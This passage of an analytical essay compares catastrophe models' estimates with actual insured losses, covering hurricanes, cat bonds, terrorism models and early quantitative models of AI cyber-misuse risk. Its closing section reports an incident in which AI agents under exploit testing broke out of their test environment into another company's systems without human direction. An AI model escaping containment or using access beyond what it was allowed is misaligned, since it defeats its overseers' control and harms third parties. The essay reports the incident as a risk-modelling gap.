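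The estimates seem to have improved. All seven from before 2012 were too low, with a median ratio of 1.5, while the seven since 2017 have a median of 1.0. Actuarial Post's *Performance of industry loss estimates under the microscope* also reports that JLT Re found accuracy had improved over time. But each group covers only three disasters, and the losses from Ian and the fires may still grow.

KCC declared success too soon on its estimate for the 2017 hurricanes. It estimated $70 billion of privately insured losses from Harvey, Irma, Maria and the smaller Nate, and Insurance Journal's *2017 Hurricane Season Review and Analysis* carries the firm's claim that actual losses aligned well with this. The Geneva Association (2018), an insurers' research body, later put insured losses from Harvey, Irma and Maria alone at $92 billion, or 1.3 times KCC's figure. The higher total may include the federal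 flood programme, which would explain some of the gap.

Estimates can also be much too high, especially when an analyst has to guess how much of the damage was insured. Verisk puts the economic loss from Hurricane Milton in 2024 at $35 billion, of which $20 billion was insured. For Hurricane Helene, which struck shortly before, it puts the economic loss at $75 billion, of which $18 billion was insured. (Neither storm is in the table because Verisk does not give post-event estimates for them.) Insurance covered 57% of Milton's damage but only 24% of Helene's. An analyst who knew Helene's total damage exactly but assumed Milton's insured share would have estimated an insured loss of $43 billion, 2.4 times the actual figure.

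Disagreement between firms gives another measure of error, which can be used without knowing the final loss. After the 2005 season, Lloyd's observed that modelled losses had "varied alarmingly from model to model", as Claims Journal reported. On 2 September, the midpoint of RMS's estimate for Katrina was 2.1 times EQECAT's. If both estimates covered the same losses, at least one was wrong by a factor of 1.45 or more. For Ian, RMS's best estimate was 1.6 times CoreLogic's midpoint.

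All 14 ratios come from the post-event test. They cannot measure the effect of events missing from the event set, such as a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku, because a frequency of zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by.

### Near-term hurricane models

The best-known dispute over modelled frequencies began after the hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, which cost insurers over $80 billion. In 2006, AIR, EQECAT and RMS introduced near-term models, which assumed that over the next five years or so, a warm Atlantic would bring more hurricanes than the long-term average.

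Karen Clark, who had left AIR, reviewed these models in the actuarial periodical Risk Management (2009). She estimated from public information that AIR's and RMS's long-term models implied average insured hurricane losses of about $10 billion a year. She then applied each firm's announced increase. RMS and AIR both initially announced increases of 40%, but AIR cut its figure to 16% in 2007. EQECAT announced 35–37%.

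By this method, the near-term models implied losses for 2006–2010 of $60.4 billion for AIR, $67.2 billion for RMS and $68.2 billion for EQECAT, according to Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co*. Actual losses were $15.2 billion, so the models overestimated losses by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5.

Most of this excess came from the ordinary long-term average, not the near-term adjustment. At $10 billion a year, that average would have implied $50 billion over the five years, 3.3 times the actual loss. It accounts for $35 billion of the $45 billion by which AIR's figure was too high. The comparison is better evidence that the five years were quiet than that the near-term adjustment was wrong.

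Hurricane counts vary less than losses, so they are a slightly better test. Four hurricanes struck the United States in 2006–2008, compared with a long-term average of 5.1 every three years. Clark derived near-term figures of 6.4 to 7.2, though she notes that the firms had not published their own counts and that they expected stronger storms to cause part of the extra loss. If 7.2 was correct and hurricanes arrive independently, four or fewer would strike in about 16% of three-year periods.

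The firms replied to Clark in PropertyCasualty360. RMS said she had mistaken an average rate over many five-year periods for a prediction of how many hurricanes would strike in one of them. AIR said neither of its two hurricane models was meant to forecast coming seasons.

This is statistically correct, but it fits poorly with how the firms had introduced the models. Clark reports that AIR's first version used a forecast of sea temperatures for the next five years, and that AIR dropped the forecast in 2007. RMS had asked experts for a consensus on hurricane activity specifically in 2006–2010. If a rate applies only to one five-year period, and five years are too short to test it, later experience cannot show that the rate was wrong. Insurers and reinsurers had to decide from the scientific argument alone whether to pay for the higher modelled risk.

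EQECAT's David Smith objected to the choice of starting year. He put average hurricane losses at about $3 billion a year for 2006–2010 but $15 billion for 2004–2010, compared with the models' $12–13 billion. Starting two years earlier turns the models' large overestimate into a small underestimate. But the firms built the near-term models because of the losses of 2004 and 2005, so those losses can't also be used to test the models.

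The firms have since withdrawn much of the adjustment. *Good News, Bad News and Old News* (Lane, 2026) compares the standard and warm-sea versions of the risk figures for securities that cover American hurricanes. Expected severity was almost identical in the two, so they differed in frequency. The warm-sea version added almost 25% to the probability of a loss in 2006 and 9.2% in 2025. If two hurricanes a year strike the United States on average, the adjustment has shrunk from one extra hurricane every two years to one every five. The underlying expected losses rose over the same period, so some of the adjustment may have moved into the standard version.

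### Catastrophe bonds over 23 years

In *The ILS loss experience*, Lane (2022) studies catastrophe bonds issued from 2001 to 2020. These bonds pay a high rate of interest, but investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. Each bond's offering document gives a modelled expected loss, and Lane uses that figure, whichever firm calculated it. Nobody can revise it after the disaster, which makes the bonds a better long-run test of the models than most.

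Lane's consultancy, Lane Financial, has repeated the comparison several times. Artemis' *Modelled expected loss figures for catastrophe bonds close to reality* reports that the firm found expected and actual losses were close. The table shows three later results. Where it lists two expected losses, the higher one uses the warm-sea models.

| Period | Expected loss ($ billion) | Actual loss ($ billion) | Actual divided by expected |
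|---|---|---|---|
| First 18 years | 2.08–2.28 | 2.45 | 1.07–1.18 |
| First 22 years | 7.67 | 5.31 | 0.69 |
| First 23 years | 7.7–8.35 | 4.96 | 0.59–0.64 |

After 18 years, the models' loss estimates looked slightly too low. According to Artemis' *Risk models may under-estimate real ILS market losses*, Lane Financial suggested that investors who found the result credible should add 7.5% to the modelled loss, and warned that the gap was much wider for wildfires. Four years later, Lane and Beckwith found "certainly no support" for the criticism that models underestimate losses.

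Experience alone can't explain this reversal. The expected loss more than tripled between the two calculations, while the cumulative amount of cover less than doubled, by Lane and Beckwith's figures. The method had presumably changed too, so the fall from about 1.1 to 0.7 doesn't measure a change in the models' accuracy.

The actual losses are partly estimates too, because they include falls in the market price of bonds that have not yet paid out. At the end of 2022, prices implied that Ian had cost bondholders $1.16 billion, or about a third of the money in the affected bonds. In the modelled figures, a bond that suffers any loss loses 78.6% on average. Lane and Beckwith therefore expected the losses from Ian to grow, possibly to $2.7 billion, which would have raised the overall ratio from 0.69 to 0.89. Artemis' *Cat bond performance ahead of expectations, as losses continue to lag* reports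 that bonds instead recovered some of their value after Ian, and that the cumulative loss fell in 2023 for the first time the consultancy could recall.

Counting the bonds that lose money tests the modelled frequencies. Over 22 years, the models implied 71 bonds with losses, and 73 had them. The totals are close because errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled. For 2013–2022, the models implied 52 and 68 occurred, which leaves 19 implied and 5 actual for 2001–2012. Many bonds also cover the same places, so one storm can hit dozens of them. Lane and Beckwith count 24 bonds with losses from Ian. If Ian had stayed at sea, the actual total would have been about 49, and the modelled 71 would have seemed much too high.

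Losses were just as uneven from year to year. They exceeded the modelled figure in only five of the 22 years, and 12 years had no losses. Tomunen (2021) also found that actual bond losses were very close to the modelled ones, "albeit with large standard errors". Losses in 2025 seem to have been low again. That autumn, Lane Financial assumed a loss of about 1% for the year, against an expected 2.27%, according to Artemis (2025).

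Bonds are not a random sample of insured risks either. Investors prefer risks that they think the models describe well, so the results probably make the models look better than they are for insurance as a whole. Artemis' *Industry index cat bonds outperformed market post-hurricanes Ian and Irma* summarises a study by the investment manager Neuberger Berman that gives some support for this. The study covers 2002–2025 and separates bonds by what triggers a payment.

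Losses were far lower than modelled for bonds that pay according to the whole industry's loss. For those covering the best-studied regions and perils, the loss was only 0.1%, which was 2.8 percentage points below the modelled figure. Bonds that pay according to one insurer's own claims generally lost more, though still less than modelled. We would expect them to lose more if insurers' poor property data and claims handling add to their losses. Bonds that pay when a physical measurement, such as wind speed, passes a threshold had the highest losses, mainly in less-studied regions. Neuberger Berman prefers the industry-loss bonds as an investment, so it has an interest in the result.

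### Why refitting a model is not a test

After a miss, modellers adjust the model until it reproduces the actual loss, but this doesn't show that the model will predict the next one. If a model gives $20 billion for a hurricane that cost $30 billion, the modeller could raise the damage curve by half or add $10 billion for flooding, and either change would match the loss. For a later hurricane that brings no flooding, and for which the original model gives $10 billion, the first revision would give $15 billion and the second $10 billion.

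Reconstructing a past storm involves similar circular reasoning. Guy Carpenter explains that where there were no instruments, modellers infer the wind partly from the damage. They also use insurers' claims to map the wind. If they then run this map through the model and compare the modelled losses with the same claims, the two will agree partly because the claims helped to shape the map. Official measurements can also change. Six months after Hurricane Michael struck Florida in 2018, the National Hurricane Center raised the storm's landfall wind speed from 155 to 160 miles an hour, and its category from 4 to 5.

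A good reconstruction of a past storm is also weak evidence about the event set, the model's collection of simulated storms. Modellers build each historical storm individually but generate the simulated ones by a general method, so an error in one group need not appear in the other. Guy Carpenter recommends testing the simulated storms directly. For example, an insurer can compare how often the model produces a given wind speed at Heathrow with how often that speed appears in the weather station's long record.

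Verisk's global figures show how much the result can depend on whether the modellers have already seen the losses. Its 2025 report puts the modelled average annual loss for insured property at $152 billion. Actual insured losses, adjusted for inflation and growth in property, averaged $132 billion a year over the five years to 2024. That is 0.87 times the modelled figure, so the model looks slightly too high.

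In 2020, however, Verisk's modelled average was only $82 billion. According to the report, the value of exposed property grew by about 7% a year, which would raise that average to about $107 billion by 2024. Average annual losses over the same five years were 1.2 times that figure, so the 2020 estimate looks too low. Only the comparison with the 2020 model is a real test, because Verisk had seen the losses by the time it published the 2025 figure. It is still a rough test, because five years is a short period and part of the shortfall came from countries and perils that Verisk only modelled later.

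Verisk's *2024 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses* (2024) gave an average loss of $151 billion, almost the same as the following year's $152 billion. But only the 2024 figure included crops. Without them it was $119 billion, so the modelled average for property rose by more than a quarter in one year, about four times as fast as the property itself grew.

### Thirty years of records and a 200-year loss

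We would learn more from many years of losses than from any refitted model, but the period since Andrew is short compared with the return periods that matter most to insurers. Suppose a model gives a certain loss a return period of 200 years. If the model is right, the chance of 30 years without such a loss is 86%. If the true return period is 50 years, the loss is four times as frequent as the model implies, but the chance is still 55%. An insurer that sees no such loss for 30 years has therefore learned very little about which return period is correct. By the usual 95% standard, 30 years without the loss rules out only return periods shorter than about ten years.

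If the loss does occur within the 30 years, the evidence is stronger but not decisive. The chance of at least one such loss is 14% if the return period is 200 years and 45% if it is 50. The loss should therefore roughly triple the insurer's odds on the 50-year view. An insurer that had been 90% confident in the model would still be about 74% confident.

Researchers would need roughly 1,800 years of regional records to distinguish a 200-year return period from a 100-year one by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). That is 30 years of records from each of 60 independent regions, all adjusted to present property values and building standards.

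Insurers in northern Europe face this problem now. In Urosevic's *Why Canadian insurers can't just trust their cat models*, the catastrophe specialist Jessica Turner says the models rank windstorms as the largest cause of loss and floods second, while many insurers' claims show the opposite order. The models may overstate wind, or insurers may have become used to a lull of about 20 years. If severe windstorm losses have a return period of 50 years, the chance of going 20 years without one is 67%, so the lull is only weak evidence against the models. Modelling firms let insurers choose frequencies based on roughly the last 25 years or on a longer period, and Turner says neither is the single correct choice.

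## Why models of adversarial and novel catastrophes should err more

Insurers in northern Europe who doubt their windstorm models can look further back in the weather record. People who model terrorism, cyber attacks and pandemics have far fewer large losses to check their estimates against, so they might take the errors of hurricane and earthquake models as a minimum for their own. The argument for doing so has four premises:

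1. Natural catastrophe models rest on physical laws, long records, hazards that do not react to defences, and repeated correction by claims.
2. Even so, modelling firms' early estimates for a handful of large disasters were too low by an average factor of 1.3, with a spread of about 1.45 around that average.
3. Models of terrorism, cyber attacks and pandemics lack some or all of these supports.
4. A model that lacks a support, and has nothing to replace it, will err more.

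If all four premises hold, we should expect larger errors from these models than from hurricane models. The premises don't imply that the errors will be underestimates.

### How well the premises hold

Physics and claims data constrain natural catastrophe models less than the argument suggests. Physics limits the size of an earthquake, but modellers set the limit off Tohoku too low. They have used insurance claims to correct many damage curves, but they can't use them to correct the estimated frequency of a 500-year storm. The models' clearest advantage is that natural hazards do not react to defences. A sea wall does not make the next tsunami strike somewhere else, although it may encourage people to build behind it.

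The measured errors are also hard to use as a baseline, because the firms made those estimates after the disaster had happened. A terrorism model might estimate losses after an event more accurately than a hurricane model, because adjusters know which few blocks to inspect after a bombing, whereas a hurricane can damage buildings across several states. RMS's *Twenty Years Since 9/11* (2021) notes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged a very small area, although they cost insurers $47 billion.

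The argument is stronger for estimates made before an attack, because they depend on the event set, the part of the model where an opponent matters most. But the baseline from natural catastrophe models includes no measured error for event sets, because the historical record is too short to test their rarest events.

How many supports are missing depends on the type of catastrophe.

| Support | Terrorism | Cyber attacks | Pandemics |
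|---|---|---|---|
| Physical laws | Govern blast and fire, but not the choice of target | Almost none | Biology limits how a disease spreads, but not how governments respond |
| Long record | Many small attacks, few large losses | Short, and software changes quickly | Centuries, but few severe cases |
| Hazard that ignores defences | No | No | Mostly, though pathogens evolve |
| Correction by claims | Rare for large losses | Common for small losses, rare for large ones | Rare |

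An adversary and novelty are separate reasons to expect larger errors from a catastrophe model. Terrorism modellers have more past cases than earthquake modellers, but they face an opponent. A pandemic is more like an earthquake than a terrorist attack, because no one chooses where it strikes unless someone releases the pathogen deliberately.

### What replaces the event set

Terrorism models are the best place to see how modellers deal with an opponent. RMS introduced one in 2002, but four years later Fulcher and colleagues left terrorism out of their review because they considered the field "nascent". *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models* (Mitchell and Silke, 2023) compares the three models insurers commonly use: RMS's, Verisk's Touchstone and Guy Carpenter's Sunstone. Mitchell works for Guy Carpenter, but the article harshly criticises how Sunstone calculates damage.

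Each model replaces the list of storms with lists of targets and attack types. It assigns an annual rate to every plausible pair, such as a truck bomb at a stock exchange. The rest of the calculation resembles the one for hurricanes and also ends with an exceedance probability curve.

RMS's model lists about 7,000 targets in seven countries, Touchstone about 300,000 in the United States alone, and Sunstone about 1.3 million worldwide. The smallest bomb in RMS's model weighs 272 kilograms, so it needs a vehicle. Only Sunstone includes shootings and attacks with trucks. The models therefore differ in which kinds of attack they cover, whereas hurricane modelers agree on what a hurricane is, even if their models differ on how often storms strike Miami.

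Sunstone sets the rates by counting past attacks, with a weight of 0.65 for those from the last five years, 0.25 for those from 5 to 10 years ago, 0.08 for those from 10 to 25 years ago, and 0.02 for older ones. Analysts can then use their judgement to adjust each rate by up to 20%. Favouring recent attacks makes sense when a threat can change, as it did in Spain when ETA disbanded in 2018. But it also means that an attack more than 25 years old counts for only about a thirtieth as much as one from last year, however large it was. Earthquake modellers instead search for evidence of old events, such as the deposits left by the tsunami of 869, because the largest events are usually old.

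RMS instead estimates how many attacks terrorists will attempt in a year and what share the authorities will stop. If terrorists attempt ten attacks a year and the authorities stop 95%, one succeeds every two years on average, but if they stop 90%, one succeeds every year. An error of five percentage points in that share can therefore change the estimated frequency by a factor of two. Modellers can hardly check the share, because incident data mostly records attacks that succeeded to some degree, and Mitchell and Silke note that nobody without security clearance knows how many plots the authorities foiled. In *Terrorism Threats and the Insurance Market*, his testimony to Congress on behalf of RMS, Ulrich (2006) says the firm used only open sources and would have liked figures on undisclosed plots.

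Modellers can learn something about likely targets from past attacks. Ulrich reports that about 45% of large jihadist attacks struck a country's political or economic capital, and two-thirds struck one of its five main cities. RMS's *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk* accordingly places more than 75% of the expected annual loss in five American urban areas. An attacker who wants publicity is predictable in the choice of city, but may still avoid its best-guarded building and strike the one next door.

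### What replaces the vulnerability curve

Modellers have good evidence for some of the damage that terrorists can do. A blast follows the same physics whoever causes it, so modellers can use weapons tests and structural engineering. RMS and Touchstone adjust the damage for a building's height, construction and use. Sunstone draws rings around the bomb and applies the same percentage loss to every building within a given ring. None of the three models accounts for fire spreading beyond the immediate target, which could be a serious omission in a dense city.

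Terrorism models have far fewer insured losses to check their curves against than hurricane models do. Many attacks have been recorded, but few caused large losses. Moody's RMS (2023) notes that people commonly cite terrorism's short record to explain insurers' caution, though its own catalogue holds more than 125,000 attacks. Mitchell and Silke reproduce a list of the ten costliest attacks, in which the September 11 attacks account for $21.0 billion of property damage and lost business income, in 2005 dollars. The other nine together cost $4.5 billion. A curve fitted to total losses would therefore mostly reflect the September 11 attacks.

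Modellers have almost no past cases of attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Ulrich says RMS has to use "supposition" for attacks nobody has carried out, informed by expert opinion and other material, including a survey of discussion of such weapons on jihadist websites. Modellers also have to set a maximum size for an attack, much as seismologists set a maximum size for earthquakes in the Japan Trench.

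| Weapon | Largest attack in RMS's model | Largest attack in Touchstone |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve gas | 1,000 kg | 100 kg |
| Anthrax or smallpox | 75 kg | 1 kg |
| Nuclear bomb | 5 kilotons | 50 kilotons |

The differences run in both directions, by factors of 10 to 75, and Mitchell and Silke find it difficult to justify any of the sizes. Seismologists could have checked their maximum against plate motion, but no comparable measurement exists for the largest amount of anthrax a terrorist group could release.

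### Whether attack probabilities mean anything

Some critics reject the whole approach. Their target is a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security has used:

risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × consequences if it succeeds

In 2010, Ezell and four co-authors defended the formula as a useful first-order measure. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it is the probability of an attack, an earthquake or an engineering failure.

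Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that an attacker can use information the analyst does not have, as well as the analyst's own results. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns the ranking may avoid the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail. The attacker then chooses the middle one, so the two attacks the experts ranked most likely have zero probability. If the attacker instead copies whatever the experts rank first, any ranking will be correct, even a random one.

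Keeping the analysis secret would not solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, everyone knows that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people, but the defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for both. Because the attacker wants only to succeed, he seems certain to choose B, so by the formula the defender should concentrate on B.

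But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether B would work. If it would, which has a 60% chance, the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which the defender has left unprotected. Brown and Cox calculate that concentrating the budget on B saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting it saves 576,000. The table converts their example into expected deaths and adds the case in which the attacker can test both plans and prefers A if both would work.

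| Defence | Attacker cannot test the plans | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split the budget | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who follows the formula expects 60,000 deaths. The true expectation is three times as high if the attacker can test B, and almost six times as high if the attacker can test both, even though all the defender's probabilities were correct given what the defender knew. A hurricane's path doesn't depend on the condition of a city's levees, so no natural catastrophe model has this source of error.

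Past data can mislead a defender in the same way. In Brown and Cox's next example, type B attacks work better than type A for both skilled and unskilled attackers. Skilled attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and unskilled attackers 5% with A and 10% with B. But skilled attackers had mostly used A and unskilled ones B, so A succeeded 46% of the time overall and B only 11%, which makes A look like the greater danger. A defender who therefore strengthened the defences against A would push both groups towards B.

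Ezell and a colleague answered in a letter that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove Brown and Cox's methods would work on a real problem. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that nobody can account for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

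The counterexamples prove that the formula can mislead, but not how often it does. Brown and Cox also accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, so their objection applies most directly to models that give each attack a fixed probability. RMS claims its model does better than that. Insurance Journal's *RMS Unveils Game Theory-Based Terrorism Risk Model* (2002) describes simulated "swarm attacks", in which terrorists strike many similar targets at once before security can improve. Ulrich says the model also represents how stronger defences change terrorists' choices. But such a model needs the attackers' aims and knowledge as inputs, and analysts can observe these least.

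Either side could settle the dispute by showing whether the probabilities predict attacks, but neither does. Brown and Cox say nobody has shown that the formula does better than random guessing. They cite research in which experts' forecasts of political events were slightly less useful than random guesses, though it was not specifically about terrorist attacks. Ezell had pointed to a military early-warning system for political crises that aimed for 80% accuracy. Its evaluators found that a model could come close to this target mainly by assuming that present conditions would continue. Such a model misses every new conflict, and new conflicts are what users most want to know about.

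Insurers have partly avoided the problem. Ulrich describes an insurer that caps its exposure at $500 million within any circle of 400 metres and requires that a two-ton bomb anywhere in the country cost it no more than $100 million. These limits hold wherever the attacker strikes, and the insurer considers probabilities only after setting them. Brown and Cox similarly recommend choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest across everything the attacker might know. In the table above, that means splitting the budget.

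The limits still depend on finding the worst spot. Mitchell and Silke show that RMS's search, which lays circles on a fixed grid, can miss a cluster of neighbouring buildings that falls between the circles. Such a miss would matter more for an attacker looking for the largest target than for a random hazard.

### Projections against results

Terrorism losses since 2001 seem to have been lower than modellers feared. In September 2005, RMS reported a growing risk of extreme attacks in the United States over the next five years, according to Claims Journal's *RMS Model Reports Increased Risk of Extreme U.S. Terrorism Losses* (2005). But RMS's *Managing the Changing Landscape of Terrorism Risk* (2014) says the risk of a large attack had been falling since 2007. By 2023, Moody's RMS described frequent small attacks with "minimal insurable damages". RMS also revised its model after large attacks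 became 15% rarer in many cities, according to Insurance Post's *15% drop in large-scale terror attacks prompts RMS model update*.

There is less evidence about models of cyber attacks. Verisk's *Modeling Natural and Man-Made Catastrophe*, a brochure from November 2025, says the firm models these attacks, but the brochure does not compare modelled losses with actual ones. Claims from ordinary break-ins can help test a cyber model's estimates of smaller losses, but they reveal little about the losses from a flaw in software that thousands of companies share. That would be a common-cause failure, like the one in the New Orleans floodwalls.

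The same brochure lists a pandemic model, again without results. Covid-19 gave modellers one severe case, but a fair test would need estimates made before 2020 that covered the same losses as the claims. The insured loss also depended on which businesses governments closed and whether policies covered the closures, so a model could predict the number of infections correctly and still miss the loss by a wide margin.

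Of the three, therefore, only the terrorism record indicates whether estimates were too high or too low, and it suggests they were too high. But two quiet decades, like the lull in European windstorms, are only weak evidence against a model.

Terrorism modellers also face a difficulty that hurricane modellers do not. A warning can lead the police to watch the right people and prevent the attack. The low loss then makes the warning look mistaken, even if it was correct when the analyst gave it. RMS's *Fifteen Years After 7/7* (2020) treats the 2005 London bombings as a chance to validate its model, but the bombings could test only part of it. Four men carried the bombs, so each bomb must have weighed far less than the smallest one that Mitchell and Silke list for RMS.

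### What a wider error does to a rare loss

Even if errors are equally likely in both directions, underestimating their spread makes extreme losses look too rare. Suppose a modeller puts the median loss from an attack at $10 billion and assumes a spread of a factor of 1.45, like that of the natural catastrophe estimates. If the logarithms of the losses are normally distributed, a loss above $24 billion is 2.33 standard deviations above the median and has a 1% chance. If the true standard deviation of the logarithms is twice as large, the same threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the median, and the chance of exceeding it is 12%.

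| Probability according to the model | True spread 1.5 times as large | Twice as large | Three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 26% | 33% |
| 1% | 6% | 12% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 15% |

When a model underestimates the spread of losses, its proportional error is greater for rarer large losses. If the true spread is double the modeled spread, a large loss with a modeled probability of 10% is 2.6 times as likely as the model implies, but one with a modeled probability of 0.1% is about 60 times as likely. Very small losses also become more common, with the chance of a loss below $4.2 billion rising from 1% to 12%. The mean loss still rises from $10.7 billion to $13.2 billion, although the median stays at $10 billion, because the larger losses add more dollars than the smaller ones subtract.

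The model may also be wrong in a way that no spread describes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. For a catastrophe X:

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a model gives an attack an annual probability of 0.0001, or once in 10,000 years. We trust the model 90%, and if it is unsound we would put the probability at 0.01. Then:

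P(X) = 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00109

The attack is about 11 times as likely as the model implies. The case in which the model is wrong accounts for 92% of that probability, so improving the model's own calculation would hardly change the estimate.

Ord and colleagues divide soundness into an adequate theory, an adequate model based on that theory, and correct calculations. If these have probabilities of 97%, 95% and 98%, the whole has about a 90% chance of being sound. They also offer some evidence that flaws are common. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

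They consider the objection that a flaw could just as well mean the true probability is lower, and answer that almost any alternative to a very small estimate is higher. This does not hold for moderate probabilities. If the model had given 5% instead of 0.01%, the same formula would lower the estimate to 4.6%. A modeller can therefore overestimate the probability of ordinary attacks while underestimating that of extreme ones.

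A second, independent model would reduce the doubt. If both models gave 0.0001 and each independently had a 10% chance of being unsound, both would be unsound only 1% of the time, and the probability would fall to about 0.0002. But all three commercial terrorism models combine records of past attacks with expert opinion, so agreement among them reduces the doubt less.

### Objections to the transfer

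No data show how much wider the errors should be. The doubled spread in the calculation above is an assumption, and the table shows how much the result depends on it. The second calculation also depends on an assumed value. If the probability under an unsound model were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the result would be 0.00019, less than a fifth as large. The argument supports adding a margin to a modelled tail probability, but it does not justify doubling the hurricane error and presenting the product as a measurement.

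Insured loss can also be a misleading measure of model error for these catastrophes. Part of the measured error for hurricanes came from disputed policies, litigation and builders' prices, none of which would affect a forecast of deaths. Policy terms can also hide errors. Suppose a model predicts $10 billion of damage from a radioactive bomb and the true figure is $50 billion, but the policies exclude contamination and pay only $1 billion for the blast. If the model predicted that $1 billion correctly, the realised-to-modelled ratio for insured loss is 1.0, even though the total damage was five times the estimate.

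A more serious objection is that people can intervene in man-made risks, and this intervention could replace some of the missing supports. Ulrich argues that fifty tropical storms could form in one season, but nobody could plan fifty major attacks on the United States without a single arrest. He concludes that the frequency of successful attacks is less uncertain than that of hurricanes that reach land. Woo (2013), also testifying for RMS, calls the frequency of attacks on the United States "quite narrowly bounded" and estimates that a plot with ten members has a 5% chance of escaping detection.

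This is right about the number of attacks but not about the expected loss. If the true rate of major attacks is between 0.05 and 0.5 a year, the number in any year will almost always be zero or one, a narrower range than for hurricanes. But the expected loss is ten times as high at a rate of 0.5 as at 0.05. By contrast, a century of records is enough to estimate the average number of American hurricanes to within about 10%.

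Ulrich himself says the largest uncertainty is how severe extreme chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks would be, and that the worst could ruin property insurers worldwide. Police work makes such attacks less likely, but it doesn't help modellers estimate how much one would cost.

Intervention can also raise the risk. After 2001, the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism. Brown and Cox argue that this weakens building owners' incentive to protect themselves, which may leave more attractive targets and make attacks more likely. A modeller would have to predict how owners respond to the insurance and how attackers respond to what the owners do.

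## What the baseline says about models of AI risk

Models of AI risk have to account for both adversaries and novelty. People can use AI systems to attack, and the systems change so fast that past losses soon become a poor guide to future ones. An AI system can also do damage that nobody intended. Published attempts to model these losses range from a list of categories to estimates in dollars, and nobody seems to have compared any of them with actual losses.

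### Six event families and nine attack scenarios

The list of categories comes from CyberCube (2026), a company that sells cyber risk analytics to insurers. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *Machine State of Mind*, sort AI losses into six "event families":

1. Legal liability for the way a system was built, such as training it on copyrighted books
2. Bad information that a person then acts on
3. Bad decisions that the system carries out itself
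4. Injury and physical damage
5. Attacks that use AI or exploit it
6. The failure or withdrawal of an AI service that many companies use

The examples include a $1.5 billion copyright settlement and a $25.6 million fraud in which an employee joined a video call with faked colleagues. But the families have no frequencies or loss amounts, so an insurer can't draw an exceedance probability curve from them.

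Researchers at SaferAI and other organisations have gone further. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one they multiply four factors:

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

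An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the third factor is itself a product. If an attack has eight steps and each has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have worked, the whole attack succeeds 17% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 90%, the attack succeeds 43% of the time, or 2.6 times as often.

Murray and colleagues first estimate the factors for attackers who get little or no help from AI, mostly from data a few years old. They then ask how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given test problem. The problems come from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports an earlier, smaller trial of the approach, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general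 method.

Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues asked a language model to answer as five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. When they used both methods on the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of the other factors were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk based on the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times as large as the increase based on the model's.

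A third kind of estimate comes from asking experts instead of building a model. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks. The experts put the chance that AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm at one in five over the next five years. At a constant rate, that is about 4.4% a year, or a return period of 23 years. This is a frequency with no estimate of the damage to expect, since AI could gain a dangerous capability without causing a loss.

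The table places the two more detailed efforts in the five modules of a catastrophe model.

| Module | CyberCube | SaferAI | Comparison with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Six families without frequencies | Nine scenarios, with numbers of attackers and attempts | Past attacks inform the estimates without AI |
| Hazard | None | Attackers' skill with AI, inferred from benchmarks | Benchmarks measure skill on test problems only |
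| Exposure | Questions that insurers should ask customers | A type of target, such as a small company | None |
| Vulnerability | None | Chance that each step succeeds, and damage per success | Past attacks inform the estimates without AI |
| Financial | A grid in which insurers mark what their policies cover | None, since the model estimates total economic damage | None |

The SaferAI model is calibrated on historical data, so the same data can't also test it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data links a benchmark score to a change in any of the four factors. The model is meant to estimate the effect of AI, and that estimate therefore depends entirely on judgement.

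### An attack without an attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. The agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and says that no human directed the agents' dangerous actions.

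None of the nine scenarios SaferAI published seven months earlier includes such an event, because each starts with a human attacker. With no attackers, the product of the four factors is zero, just as the modelled frequency of a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku was zero before 2011.

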